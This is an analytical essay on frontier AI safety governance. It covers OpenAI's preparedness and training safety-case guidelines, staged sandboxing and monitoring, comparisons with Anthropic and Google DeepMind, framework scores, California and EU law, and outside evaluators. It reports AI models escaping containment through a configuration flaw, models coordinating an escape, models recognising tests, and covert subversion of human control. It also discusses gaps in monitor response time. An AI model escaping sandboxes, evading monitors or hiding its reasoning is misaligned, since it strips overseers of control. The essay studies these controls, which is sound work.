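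At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The committee can also delay a release until a model meets its safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

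### Where OpenAI relies on judgement

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European rules. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that roughly indicate a model's tier. Some can show that the model hasn't reached a new tier, but none can prove that it has. The company therefore adds evidence from expert red teams and outside evaluators, then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

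When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it has sometimes taken the cautious approach of treating the model as though it had. The framework is less helpful when the doubt is about safeguards. The remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins", but OpenAI attaches no number to either phrase. If the invented chatbot had 28 successful misuses a year, two reviewers could disagree about whether to approve it and both claim to have followed the policy.

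OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. A later reviewer can treat those changes as a list of reasons to test again.

In the framework, OpenAI also decides not to rely on tests for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations during elections, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That is plausible, since a campaign depends on how people use a model over time. But monitoring can begin only once the model is in use, and OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory.

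OpenAI concentrates its weapons testing on biological and chemical threats, and gives biological tests priority because the potential harm is greater. It leaves nuclear weapons off its test list, arguing that anyone building one also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information. This decision relies on barriers outside the company's control, so OpenAI would need to revisit it if those barriers weakened.

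OpenAI protects model weights with encryption, multi-factor authentication, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve certain actions. It aligns its security programme with international standards and has outside auditors examine it. Such audits mostly check whether measures have been implemented, so much of the confidence that they prevent theft still rests on the judgement that they are good standard practices.

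### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards successful attempts. It proposes that no such run on a leading model should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI ultimately wants full safety cases, but calls them an "aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

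The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team documents how it will keep the model well behaved, contain it, and monitor it. Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, review the result, and each can veto the training run.

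The guidelines still apply once training starts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a flaw that may invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and OpenAI should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

Many of the proposed measures are tests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to use saved versions of the model to attack the sandbox that holds it, and to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do.

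The dissent report is a sensible defence against the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues criticised, because it gives someone the job of finding what the team left out. Its value depends on whether the dissenter can criticise senior colleagues without damaging their career. OpenAI plans to count safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for each run, which may help. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them, and they covered only reinforcement learning, not the release or everyday use of a model.

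### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also covers deployment. OpenAI organises its protections in four layers and divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees, and use by outsiders. It relies on different protections at each stage, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next.

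During research, OpenAI is less sure that a model will behave well, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains its leading models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually try to break out of containment. On 20 September, a model in training escaped, using a configuration flaw to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

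OpenAI employees later let a model use the internet, internal messages and company code. The model needs this access to do its work, so a sandbox can't protect much. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour, controls built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring.

This shift greatly changes how much evidence each protection needs. Suppose a model carries out 100,000 tasks at each stage, with these invented rates:

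| Stage | Harmful attempts by the model | Attempts that get past the sandbox | Attempts that the monitor also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 (1% of tasks) | 10 (1%) | 1 (10%) |
| Employee use, without a sandbox | 10 (0.01% of tasks) | 10 (100%) | 1 (10%) |

To keep the risk the same without the sandbox, the model has to misbehave 100 times less often. An evaluator would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a harmful attempt instead of about 300, and even those would mislead if the model recognised the tests. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a study of how agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and real use, so the company knows of the problem.

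OpenAI also uses a model's abilities to decide where it must add monitoring. In August 2026, it required live monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model. It extended the rule to every use of tools by the more powerful Astra once it thought Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity, which is a good reason not to monitor everything equally closely.

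A test of the whole system should also measure how long people take to order a stop, as well as how many harmful actions the monitor detects. Under its August targets, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI has since built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but the delay before somebody gives the instruction matters more.

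It is less clear who makes the final decision. OpenAI writes in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording doesn't make clear when a review is compulsory.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers use a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic's (version 2.2) and Google DeepMind's (version 3.0). Both companies define levels of dangerous ability and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one.

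The definitions leave much to judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for such weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Neither definition settles whether a result like the one from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial means a model has reached the threshold, so somebody at the company has to decide.

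*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares who reviews such decisions under the 2025 policies:

| Developer | Who reviews |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in high-risk cases |
| Google DeepMind | Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, when a model reaches an alert threshold |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, which reports to the leadership and the board committee |

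For models that might pursue goals of their own, Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic therefore had the burden of proof, but it also decided what counted as acceptable. The company replaced this version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

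### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies' policies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

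| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can adopt audits and risk officers from other industries. Analysing AI risks requires methods that researchers are still developing, and even the combined best practices score only 39%.

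The assessment sets out how a company should prove that its safeguards are strong enough. The company first states the most risk it will tolerate. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards, and uses a risk model to show that meeting the standard keeps the risk within the limit. If an AI model reaches the danger level and the safeguards don't meet the standard, the company pauses.

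For the invented chatbot, the danger sign could be that the model gives novices real help towards making a pathogen, and the standard could be that the safeguards together stop at least 95% of serious attempts. If the classifier performs as estimated, they stop 97.2% and the provider could continue. If the classifier stops only half of the attempts that get past the refusals, they stop 86% and the provider would have to pause. Everyone would know in advance which decision follows from which test result.

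The companies' policies fall far short of this. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Without a defined limit on risk, nobody can work out whether the safeguards should stop 95% of attempts or 99.9%. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and their plans for keeping control of AI systems mostly described open research problems.

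These scores measure written commitments, so a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them may score higher than one that does careful work but writes little about it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their grading involved subjective judgement. They did the work at SaferAI, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both the assessment and the proposal that supplied its benchmark. Someone who prefers a different approach to risk could reasonably give different marks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their practices since the assessment, so the scores are a poor guide to what they do now.

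### What the law requires

A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories give regulators a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks. The code requires measurable risk tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. This makes developers plan before a danger appears, but they still define the tiers and choose most of the measures themselves.

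The code also lets a developer reuse some earlier work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Reusing evidence about a model's abilities is reasonable, because a small update may leave them unchanged, but reusing evidence about safeguards is riskier, because new attacks can make that evidence out of date even if the model stays the same.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop 95% of serious attempts than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

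*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design safeguards and disclose their evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims about risks and how well their practices work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Ziosi and her co-authors expect the law to produce evidence for later rules, as Casper and colleagues wanted process rules to do.

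The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Until it does, the state will rely more on trust than on verification. The report's contributors have links to several sides of the debate. One writer now works for Anthropic, another has moved to California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field and don't invalidate the report, but they illustrate how few experts are independent of the AI companies.

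### Is there a public rule for choosing?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a rule for deciding which safeguards to test, which to accept on judgement and which to drop. METR found nine common elements in 12 developers' policies, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for stopping development. None of these elements covers how a company chooses which safeguards to test.

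AISI has not published such a rule either, as far as its public documents show. Its findings and its October 2026 list of practices show what it considers important, but not why it tested one safeguard before another. The European code and SB 53 require developers to explain much of their approach, but don't prescribe how to choose which measures to test and which to accept on expert judgement.

The closest thing to a public rule for deciding which measures to test is the requirement that more capable models have stronger protection. OpenAI, for example, requires monitoring for models of a certain capability. But this only determines where a safeguard must be present, and a company could meet the requirement with a monitor it had barely tested.

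Companies have fair reasons for secrecy. A published list of untested safeguards would help attackers, and a rigid rule could become outdated within months. A company could still publish its general criteria, such as testing first the safeguards whose failure would raise the risk most, and give the detailed list to an institute in confidence.

### When developers choose their own tests

Without a public rule for choosing what to test, a company can favour tests that its safeguards will probably pass. Suppose a provider has ten safeguards and privately suspects that two are weak. An institute that tested three at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one weak safeguard, but a provider that chose the three itself could leave both out. It could then publish only true results and still give readers far too favourable an impression.

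This can happen without a company intending to deceive anyone. Engineers prefer tests that are quick and easy to interpret, and a team behind schedule on a product has little reason to look for another problem. Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for the company, although some are responsible for safety.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, argues that the company's nonprofit parent must answer for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's employees decided how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume. State attorneys general had secured commitments about this kind of decision when OpenAI restructured.

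In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and some evidence supports OpenAI. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, and the delay had a commercial cost.

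A developer's engineers know which parts of a system are new, which were built in a hurry and which have already caused trouble. Without that knowledge, an outsider choosing the tests might spend months on a classifier that the company was about to replace. An institute could reduce the conflict of interest by asking the developer for a complete list of safeguards and for the ones its engineers trust least, and then choosing the tests itself.

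### When outsiders lack access

Institutes can test models before release only if developers cooperate. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access. AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, so even a short interruption could let a flaw reach the public. Giving AISI this power would require legislation.

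OpenAI now gives private assessors more access than it used to. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four organisations, which will receive internal material such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's assignment comes closest to checking whether OpenAI chose the right tests, because it will look for gaps in the tests of model behaviour that the company runs after the main training.

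Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
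- A monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is much more useful than a general certificate of safety, because each claim can fail separately. If Apollo finds, for example, that a monitor can't detect the reasoning, the claim that models have not attempted subversion also weakens, since OpenAI might have missed the attempts.

The terms limit what readers will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That keeps readers from assuming that missing evidence means Apollo found no problem, but they still can't judge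 what was left out.

thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Assessors who receive only what a particular evaluation needs can check the questions in their contract. They are less likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

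OpenAI's latest proposal would make outside access even more important. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of ability. For the first level, they suggest focusing on whether people can still monitor how the model works. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

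They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next level, and its developer would not yet have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. If regulators adopt such a scheme, they will need to check both the tests and the measurement that triggers them.
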